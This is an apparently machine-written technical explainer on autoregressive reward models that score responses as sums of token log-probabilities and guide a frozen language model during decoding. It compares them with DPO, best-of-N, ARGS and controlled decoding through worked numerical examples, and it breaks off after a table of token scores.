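# Autoregressive reward models: rewards written as token log-probabilities and used to guide text generation

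## Background: rewards for whole responses and the choice of the next token

An autoregressive reward model is a language model that scores a response by summing the log-probabilities it gives to the response's successive tokens. Developers train it on people's choices between complete responses, then use it to steer a second language model during text generation, without changing the second model's weights. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the method. The appeal is largely that it avoids the cost of retraining. Fitting a large language model to people's preferences normally means retraining it, and retraining it again when the preferences change. A separate and often smaller reward model can steer the large model instead, provided it can supply a score as each token is chosen. Ordinary reward models cannot do this because they are trained to score only finished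 responses.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a special end-of-sequence token. The process is called autoregressive because each output token becomes part of the next input. Researchers also call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as $\pi$.

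The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token in position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, of which the middle token accounts for two thirds. The split involves no approximation, however long the response.

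Language models learn from this same quantity. In the first and most expensive stage of training, developers raise the average log-probability of the tokens in an enormous body of text. Every token counts equally, whether the writing is good or bad. The resulting model cannot tell a response people like from one they dislike (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), so that information has to come from another source.

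### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data for a reward model usually comes from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which gives a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. One widely used collection is HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which has 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples according to *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024). The labels are opinions, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may favour a long response because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident tone in a wrong answer. A model fitted to the labels can learn the same habits.

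To turn choices into numbers, nearly everyone uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward $r$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

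Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 73%, 88% and 95%. Rewards have no natural zero, because adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predictions. Much of the later mathematics depends on being able to shift rewards in this way.

The formula also assumes that each response has one fixed value and that annotators' judgments vary around it by random noise with a particular distribution, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. These assumptions would fit poorly if the annotators were split into two groups with opposite tastes.

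The usual reward model is itself a language model with a small alteration. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe: start from a fine-tuned language model and add a linear layer on top, whose output is a single number. That number often comes from the model's internal state at the end-of-sequence token, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject. Training minimises

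$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. If the model puts the preferred response ahead by 1, the loss for that pair is 0.31; if it puts the rejected one ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31. Nobody has to tell the model what reward any response deserves. The result is a response-level reward model, or "trajectory-level" in many papers, and its training data contain no judgment at all about half a response.

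### The KL-regularised objective

With a reward model in hand, developers can adjust a language model to earn high rewards. Doing only that goes wrong. The reward model is accurate on text like the text it learned from, and a language model under pressure to score well can drift away from such text or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, therefore puts a price on distance from the starting model:

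$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

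This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The probability of each response under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the base model multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a proof in a few lines by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

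Suppose the base model gives only two responses to some prompt, A with probability 80% and B with probability 20%, and the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B. The solution raises the probability of B to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and to 65% at $\beta = 0.5$. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of B falls back towards 20%. A response that the base model would never produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward.

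Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the solution to express the reward as $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, takes the place of the base model. Computing $Z(x)$ takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Substituting the remaining log-ratio term into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself. Minimising this loss on preference pairs fine-tunes the language model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The tuned model still defines an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log-ratio between it and the reference model. DPO still requires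 retraining the model that will produce the text.

### From complete responses to the next token

The formula for $\pi^*$ weights complete responses, and there are far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about $6 \times 10^{44}$ different strings are only ten tokens long. RLHF and DPO get round this by training a new model to approximate $\pi^*$. Guided decoding leaves the base model frozen and alters its next-token probabilities during generation, and for that one needs the next-token version of $\pi^*$. The rules of conditional probability supply it:

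$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\cdot\; \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over every way the base model might carry on after $y_t$. So the right weight for a candidate token depends on all the responses that could follow from it, and the reward model has a number only for each finished one. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, call the exact calculation intractable. Every practical method replaces that expectation with something cheaper, or does without it.

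Best-of-N uses the reward model only to score complete responses, as it was trained to do. The base model generates N responses, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This requires generating N full responses for every one delivered, and the choice has to wait until all N are complete. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this delay as intolerable for long outputs such as essays. Best-of-N is also unlikely to find a good response when the base model rarely produces one. If one response in a thousand is good, ten draws will include a good one about 1% of the time.

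More generally, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, a bound that Mudgal and colleagues use. The bound is 1.4 for N = 10 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000, so each further step away from the base model requires multiplying the number of drafts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the model and the reward, best-of-N approaches the KL-regularised optimum, but with N growing exponentially in the length of the response. Best-of-N is still a hard baseline to beat. It outperformed the token-by-token methods when Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of steering frozen models in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

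*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) chooses each token using a reward model that scores only finished text. At each position, the method takes several candidate tokens (ten in the paper's experiments), has a language model complete the response after each one, and scores the completed texts. It then weights each candidate's probability by the exponential of its score. For a 100-token response, completing ten candidates at every position means generating roughly 50,000 tokens, and each candidate's score is still based on a single sampled continuation.

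The model that writes the completions must also have been trained already to match people's preferences, for instance with DPO, and the method adjusts that same model's probabilities. Chakraborty and colleagues also handle the case where the model was trained for a different reward from the one now wanted, by reweighting the scores. In both cases someone must already have done the retraining that guided decoding is meant to avoid, although such models are often free to download.

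ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, takes the cheaper course of scoring the unfinished text as it stands. For each of the $k$ tokens that the base model rates most likely, it computes

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

with $v$ the candidate token and $w$ a weight on the reward. It then takes the token with the highest total, or samples in proportion to the exponentiated totals. With $k = 10$, the value in most of their tests, that means ten reward evaluations per token and no completions.

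The reward model, however, learned only from finished responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses does not constrain the rewards of partial ones. A model could fit the preference data perfectly while giving every unfinished text a reward of zero and putting the whole reward on the last token, so its guidance would change nothing until then. Training permits this behaviour, but a real network need not show it. In experiments by Khanov and colleagues, ARGS raised the average reward over plain decoding, so the scores of unfinished text are somewhat informative, although the same reward model both guided the text and scored the results. They also found that raising $w$ past a certain point lowered the reward, and they suspect that a heavy weight favours short-term gains.

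The obvious fix is to train the reward model on unfinished responses. Rashid and colleagues cut the preferred and the rejected response to the same number of tokens, label the first fragment as better, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss at every length. With unlimited data, the difference between two fragments' scores would then reflect the probability that the first belongs to a winning response and the second to a losing one, which is a sensible quantity for guiding generation. But each fragment gets its label from the full response, so if a response is rejected for a disastrous sixth paragraph, its five excellent opening paragraphs are labeled as worse too. Rashid and colleagues also show that each resulting token choice corresponds to a ratio of two different optimal policies, one for fragments of the current length and one for fragments a token shorter, rather than to a single $\pi^*$.

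Controlled decoding, from Mudgal and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the value function, which is the expected reward of the finished response if the base model continues from the current prefix. They give two ways to train this network. In the first, which follows an earlier method named FUDGE, the base model generates complete responses, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict the final score from every prefix. In the second, CD-Q, the network learns to match its value for a prefix to the average of its own values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the true reward is used only at the end of the response. During generation, controlled decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by $\exp(\lambda V)$, where $V$ is the predicted value and $\lambda$ is the strength of control. Chittepu and colleagues found CD-Q the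 strongest of the token-level methods they tried, and attribute this to its learned estimate of future reward.

The expected reward differs from the expectation in the exact rule, which averages the exponential of the reward. If one token leads with equal chance to a response worth 2 or a response worth −2, and another always leads to a response worth 0, both have an expected reward of zero, so controlled decoding leaves their relative odds unchanged. The exact rule at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the first token relative to the second by 3.8, because the exponential makes the good response raise the average more than the bad one lowers it. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the whole-response objective behind RLHF and DPO. Chakraborty and colleagues add that the value assumes the unguided base model will write the rest of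 the response, although the guided model will write something different.

Controlled decoding also needs two rounds of training before it can guide generation. The first trains the reward model, and the second trains a value function that turns the reward for a whole response into scores for individual tokens. Xu and colleagues avoid the second round by using a reward model whose output is already a sum of token scores.

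## Writing the reward as a sum of token log-probabilities, and training it

Writing $\pi_r$ for the reward model's probabilities, Xu and colleagues define the reward of a response as

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Each term in the sum is the score of one token. The definition uses no second model, so it is the log-probability form of the reward.

A response-level reward model can output any number for any response, but a log-probability is never positive. The corresponding probabilities must also add up to one over all possible responses, so raising the reward of one response lowers the rewards of others. A model restricted to log-probabilities can still represent the same preferences as an ordinary reward model, because preference data never determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt.

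### Rewards that give the same preferences

Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$ for some function $f$. For example, $r'$ might be 5 higher than $r$ for every answer to a question about cooking and 40 lower for every answer to a request for a poem. A reward function's equivalence class is the set of all reward functions equivalent to it.

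Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards. The same holds under the Plackett-Luce model, the usual assumption when annotators rank several responses. In this model, the annotator picks each response as the best with probability proportional to its $e^r$, then picks from the remaining responses in the same way until all are ranked. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every $e^r$ by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels at every pick.

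Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective. Adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies every product $\pi_{\text{base}} \exp(r/\beta)$ and their sum $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels when we divide by $Z(x)$. A reward model therefore only needs to be able to represent one member of each class.

The argument assumes that both responses answer the same prompt. Finding the worst answer a chatbot gave all day would require comparing rewards across prompts, and those comparisons depend on $f(x)$, which the preference pairs contain no information about.

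### Turning any reward into a log-probability

Take any reward $r$ and subtract from it the logarithm of a sum over all possible responses $z$:

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_z \exp r(x,z).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so $\hat r$ is equivalent to $r$. The exponential of $\hat r$ is $\exp r(x,y) / \sum_z \exp r(x,z)$, which is a probability distribution because it is positive and sums to one over all responses. The chain rule splits any distribution over complete responses into a product of next-token probabilities, so $\hat r$ has the token-by-token form that the definition requires. Every equivalence class therefore contains a log-probability.

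The class contains only one log-probability. Suppose $\log \pi_1$ and $\log \pi_2$ were both in it. They would differ by some $f(x)$, so $\pi_2(y \mid x) = \pi_1(y \mid x)\,e^{f(x)}$. Summing both sides over all responses gives $1 = e^{f(x)}$, so $f(x) = 0$ and $\pi_1 = \pi_2$. Xu and colleagues prove both existence and uniqueness, and extend the result to rewards of the form $\beta \log \pi_r$ for any positive constant $\beta$. The subtracted term is then $\beta \log \sum_z \exp(r(x,z)/\beta)$.

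They state these results without conditions, but the results require the sum over $z$ to be finite. With no limit on length, there are infinitely many responses, so the sum is infinite if every response has a reward of 0, or if the rewards have any fixed lower bound. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each further token multiplies the number of possible responses by 30,000, so rewards that depended only on length would have to fall by more than $\log 30{,}000 \approx 10.3$ per token for the sum to converge. A cap on length solves the problem because it leaves finitely many responses, and practical systems have one anyway. Xu and colleagues stop at 128 tokens in their tests on HH-RLHF.

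With a cap on response length, the theorem holds, but the distribution it provides may look nothing like a language model's. If every response of up to 128 tokens has a reward of 0, the equivalent log-probability must be the same for all of them. Nearly all possible strings are as long as the cap allows, so this $\pi_r$ almost never stops early. After 28 tokens, it gives the end-of-sequence token a log-probability of about −1,030. A network that began as a language model is unlikely to learn this distribution. It does not need to, because the preference data cover only a few responses to each prompt, and a model can fit those while remaining far from the exact distribution. How it scores responses unlike those in the data has to be measured.

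The theorem guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but a network may not be able to compute them, because doing so can be far harder than judging a complete response. Suppose the prompt is a very large number, and the reward is very high for a response that divides it (other than 1 and the number itself) and low for everything else. A response-level model could score a finished answer with one division. An autoregressive reward model has to give the divisor's first digit a high probability when the response is still empty, which amounts to finding the divisor.

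### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. The rewards are 2 for AA, 1 for AB, and 0 for BA and BB. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.107, and the logarithm of this total is 2.494. Dividing each exponential by the total gives the responses probabilities of 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083.

The next-token probabilities follow from these. Two responses begin with A, and their probabilities add up to 0.835, which leaves 0.165 for B. After a first A, the second token is A with probability 0.610/0.835 = 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. After a first B, the two tokens are equally likely. Taking logarithms gives the token scores:

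| Response | Original reward | Score of first token | Score of second token | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 | −0.181 | −0.313 | −0.494 |
| AB | 1 | −0.181 | −1.313 | −1.494 |
| BA | 0 | −1.801 | −0.693 | −2.494 |
| BB | 0 | −1.801 | −0.693 | −2.494 |

Each sum is the original reward minus 2.494, so the predicted choices are unchanged. An annotator is predicted to pick AA over AB 73% of the time with rewards of either 2 and 1 or −0.494 and −1.494.

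The original reward consisted of one number for each of four complete responses, with no information about individual tokens. The scores for single tokens come entirely from requiring the probabilities to add up to one at each step. The first A has the same score in AA as in AB, and that score depends on the rewards of both responses.

### The log-ratio form and the reference model

The implicit reward in DPO also splits by token:

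$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model it started from. A response's reward is positive if training has made the response more probable and negative if less probable. This log-ratio form can therefore also supply a score at every step. The DPO paper used the phrase "autoregressive reward models" in its author contributions note, a year before GenARM applied it to the log-probability form.

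The original derivation of DPO treats a response as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss by treating each token as a separate decision with its own reward. It shows that $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals that token's reward plus the change in a value function, which measures the future reward available to the optimal policy after allowing for the KL penalty. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, so the changes add up to minus the value at the prompt. That value is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the comparison just as $Z(x)$ does.

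Every equivalence class also has exactly one member in log-ratio form. Subtracting $\beta \log \sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x) \exp(r(x,z)/\beta)$ from any reward in the class gives this member, and its uniqueness again follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one. The conditions differ, though. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model gives every response a positive probability, since otherwise the ratio is undefined. But the log-ratio form needs no cap on length as long as the rewards have an upper limit, because the reference probabilities in the sum add up to one.

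In the toy example, suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The log-ratio rewards are then 1.316, 0.316, −0.684 and −0.684, which are the original rewards minus 0.684. The trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives the four sequences probabilities of 0.373, 0.274, 0.151 and 0.202. BB is more probable than BA, although their rewards are equal, because the reference model already favoured BB. In the log-probability form, BA and BB both have a probability of 0.083.

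The two forms are closely related. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying the reference model's probability for each complete response by that of $\pi_r$, then rescaling the products to add up to one, gives $\pi_\theta$, the exact solution of DPO.

The reference model corrects for how common a piece of text is. A rare surname lowers a response's probability under both $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so most of the effect cancels in the ratio. The log-probability form has no reference model, so the surname lowers the reward unless training has corrected for this. The choice of reference therefore matters for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use the fine-tuned model that produced the responses in the preference data. When that model is unavailable, they fine-tune a language model on the preferred responses to bring the reference closer to the source of the data.

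It is tempting to think of the log-probability form as DPO with an uninformative reference, one that chooses every token uniformly from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. A response of $T$ tokens has a log-probability of $-T \log V$ under such a model. If the preferred response has $T_w$ tokens and the rejected one $T_l$, the difference between their log-ratio rewards is

$$\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (T_w - T_l)\log V\big].$$

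The last term disappears only if the two responses are equally long. Otherwise, the uniform reference adds $\log V$ for every extra token in the longer response, which the log-probability form does not add. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and $\beta = 0.05$, ten extra tokens add about 5.2 to the reward, enough to raise the probability of preferring the longer response from 50% to 99%.

A reference model that was uniform over complete responses, rather than over tokens, would cancel whatever the responses' lengths. But this is the distribution from the expressiveness theorem, which almost always generates responses that reach the length cap. Dropping the reference model therefore changes the method, and the difference appears whenever an annotator compares a short answer with a long one.

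### The training loss and its gradient

Training uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry loss as a response-level reward model. Xu and colleagues put the sum of token scores in place of the single number and multiply it by a constant $\beta_r$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \beta_r \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big),$$

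averaged over the preference pairs. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train a single autoregressive reward model to serve several preferences and use this loss for each of them. The sign in their printed formula is reversed, so that minimising it literally would favour the rejected response, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

Write $u$ for the expression inside $\sigma$, which is the model's current estimate of how far ahead the preferred response is. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-(1 - \sigma(u))$, or $-\sigma(-u)$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

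$$\nabla L = -\beta_r\,\sigma(-u)\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_r(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_r(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big].$$

The factor $\beta_r\,\sigma(-u)$ multiplies both sums, so gradient descent raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers that of every token in the rejected response, all with the same weight. Tokens that decided the annotator's choice, such as those in an insult, get no more weight than punctuation.

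The weight depends on how wrong the model is about the pair, since $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability it gives to the annotator choosing the other response. Suppose $\beta_r = 0.05$, and the model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −130. Then $u = -1$, $\sigma(-u) = 0.73$, and each token has a weight of 0.037. If training later brings the two log-probabilities to −145 and −205, $u$ rises to 3 and the weight falls to 0.0024, so the pair has almost no further effect on the model.

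The DPO gradient has the same structure, and Rafailov and colleagues tested what happens without the weight $\sigma(-u)$. They used unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model produced little except the word "when" over and over. A reward model does not have to write anything, so a similar failure would be harder to notice, but the cause they suggest would still apply. A log-probability has no lower limit, and without the weight, training never stops lowering the log-probability of the rejected response.

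A single pair treats all the tokens in a response alike, but some differences between tokens come from cancellation in the gradient. If both responses open with the same words, those tokens have identical contexts, so their contributions cancel exactly. After the responses diverge, the cancellation is only approximate. Over many pairs, a token that appears about equally often in preferred and rejected responses, in similar contexts, gets upward and downward updates that largely offset each other. If a token appears mostly in rejected responses, training lowers its log-probability. The model therefore learns which tokens matter from patterns across the dataset, and a word that appears in only one pair gets the same treatment as its neighbours.

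Training also moves equally weighted tokens by different amounts. The network computes a raw number, or logit, for each candidate token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Training therefore hardly moves the logit of a token that already has 99% probability, but moves that of an unlikely token at nearly the full rate.

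The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both log-probabilities fall. In the later paper, Rafailov and colleagues explain why to expect this in DPO. Averaged over text drawn from the reference model, the log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from $\pi_\theta$. This average is zero when training begins and negative as soon as the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own text and their average log-ratio has to go down.

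Their experiment fits this account. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on preferences between summaries. When they fine-tuned the model first, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected summaries fell as the gap between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

The same reasoning applies to the log-probability form, because no model can give text drawn from the starting model a higher average log-probability than the starting model does. For HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues start from LLaMA-7B-SFT, which had already been fine-tuned on the preferred responses in that dataset. Training can be expected to lower the log-probability of many good responses, and to lower that of bad ones further. The reward of a single response is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the reward of another response to the same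 prompt.

### The constant $\beta_r$ and the starting model

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when $\beta_r$ times the gap in log-probability between two responses equals the log-odds of the annotators' choice. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. The gap in $\log \pi_r$ should then be $2/\beta_r$, which is 4 when $\beta_r$ is 0.5, 40 when it is 0.05, and 2,000 when it is 0.001.

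A smaller $\beta_r$ thus goes with a sharper distribution. The toy calculation so far used $\beta_r = 1$, which gives AA a probability of 0.610. At $\beta_r = 0.5$ the probability rises to 0.853, and the total score of AA, its log-probability multiplied by 0.5, is −0.079, or 2 minus 2.079. At $\beta_r = 0.05$ the model has to give AA all but about two billionths of the probability to represent the same preferences.

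The expressiveness result holds for every positive value, so it gives no guidance on which to choose. The published values span a factor of 500:

| Trained by | Starting model | Preference data | $\beta_r$ | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B-SFT | HH-RLHF | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Tulu2-7B | UltraFeedback | 0.1 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 |
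| Xu and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, helpfulness | 0.5 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| Xu and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, harmlessness | 0.01 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| Lin and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, both aims | 0.01 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2 |
| Lin and colleagues | TinyLLaMA-1.1B-Chat | 10,000 samples from HH-RLHF, three aims | 0.001 | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 |

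Xu and colleagues used a much lower learning rate for Tulu2-7B, and updated all the model's weights. In the other five cases, the researchers froze the original weights and trained small additional matrices, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) or, for PARM, a variant of it.

At the bottom of the range, training probably can't reach the exact solution. If two responses are 100 tokens long and their log-probabilities have to differ by 2,000, the tokens of the preferred response must have log-probabilities 20 higher on average than those of the rejected one. This is a probability ratio of nearly half a billion per token, which one pass over 10,000 samples is unlikely to produce. The learning rate and the amount of training then affect the scale of the rewards as much as the annotators' choices do. The constant varies even among models trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues used 0.01 for helpfulness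 when they trained their own GenARM models for comparison, while Xu and colleagues had used 0.5.

The constant $\beta_r$ also multiplies the gradient, but many optimisers largely undo this scaling, so a small $\beta_r$ does not slow training in proportion. RMSprop, which Rafailov and colleagues use for DPO, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels a constant factor. The remaining effect of $\beta_r$ is inside $\sigma(-u)$, where it determines how large a gap in log-probability has to be before a pair contributes little to the gradient.

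In DPO, a single constant scales the reward in the loss and sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so it also controls how different the finished model's text will be. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. An autoregressive reward model uses two separate constants. $\beta_r$ matters only during training, and the user sets the guidance strength $1/\beta$ when generating text. $\beta_r$ and $\beta$ are easy to confuse, partly because the reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model is $\beta_r \log \pi_r$, while the reward in the original definition is $\log \pi_r$ alone. With $\beta_r = 0.05$, the second reward is 20 times the first.

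Any autoregressive language model can serve as the starting point, because it outputs a probability for every token. All the starting models in the table had already learned to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so $\pi_r$ begins with a good command of language, but its initial rewards have nothing to do with preferences.

Suppose that the starting model gives tokens an average log-probability of −2, and that an annotator compares a response of 100 tokens with one of 150. Their rewards are −200 and −300, so after scaling by $\beta_r = 0.05$ the longer response's reward is 5 lower. The loss is 0.007 if the annotator chose the shorter response, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from the pair, and 5.007 if the annotator chose the longer one. DPO starts without this difference because $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical at the outset, so every reward is zero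 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Some of the training of an autoregressive reward model in the log-probability form therefore goes to correcting its initial preference for short and predictable text.

### Training without a reference model

Xu and colleagues argue that DPO ties the trained model to one base model because it needs a reference model during training. Their loss contains only $\pi_r$ and no reference model, so a developer can train the reward model once and later pair it with different base models, including much larger ones, or combine several reward models to guide the same base model.

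The claim is right about DPO's usual product, a fine-tuned language model that writes the text itself, but it is less convincing about rewards. The log-ratio between a DPO-trained model and its reference is itself a reward function, and it can guide a third model that played no part in the training. Rafailov and colleagues describe several existing methods that do this by multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by a power of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Lin and colleagues include a method of this type among their baselines, using DPO models trained from Alpaca-7B to guide a frozen model with 65 billion parameters. However, computing the ratio requires running the reference alongside the tuned model at every token. The log-probability form needs only $\pi_r$, so its clearest advantage is having one fewer model to run.

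The trained model's scores still reflect the tendencies of the language model it started from, because no reference model is used to subtract them. It also learns from preference pairs whose responses came from particular models. The experiments test the claim mainly across model sizes. Xu and colleagues pair reward models of 7 billion parameters with base models of up to 70 billion, and Lin and colleagues use a reward model of 1.1 billion to guide a base model of 7 billion. But the models in each pair either belong to the same series or, in the case of TinyLLaMA and LLaMA-2, share an architecture and a vocabulary. These results support using a reward model with a larger base model related to its starting model, but they don't show how well it would work with one from an unrelated family.

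## What the score of a single token means

Preference training compares totals for complete responses, but guidance during generation uses the separate terms of those totals. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the correctness of mathematical solutions with that of their steps. A language model split solutions to 500 problems into steps and judged each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. It rated 51.5% of the steps correct in solutions with a wrong final answer, and 6.6% of the steps wrong in solutions with a right one. The model will have made some mistakes, but the label of a solution is clearly a poor label for its steps. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part contributed to the outcome.

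### How far the data determine the split

If the data covered every possible response, the totals would settle the split. Only one log-probability has the right reward differences, and the chain rule divides it into next-token probabilities in only one way. Write $S$ of a prefix for the logarithm of the sum of $\exp r$ over all complete responses that begin with that prefix. Then

$$\log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = S(y_{\le t}) - S(y_{<t}).$$

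In the toy example, where AA, AB, BA and BB have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0, $S$ is 2.494 for the empty response and 2.313 after a first A. The first A therefore scores −0.181. The score depends on the rewards of all the responses that the token still allows and all those it rules out.

The log-ratio form works in the same way, except that an average over the reference model's continuations, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(r/\beta)]$, replaces the logarithm of the sum. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference probabilities used before (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), the two forms give these scores:

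| Token | Log-probability form | Log-ratio form |
|---|---|---|
| A as first token | −0.181 | 0.768 |
| B as first token | −1.801 | −0.684 |
| A after A | −0.313 | 0.547 |
| B after A | −1.313 | −0.453 |
| A after B | −0.693 | 0 |
| B after B | −0.693 | 0 |

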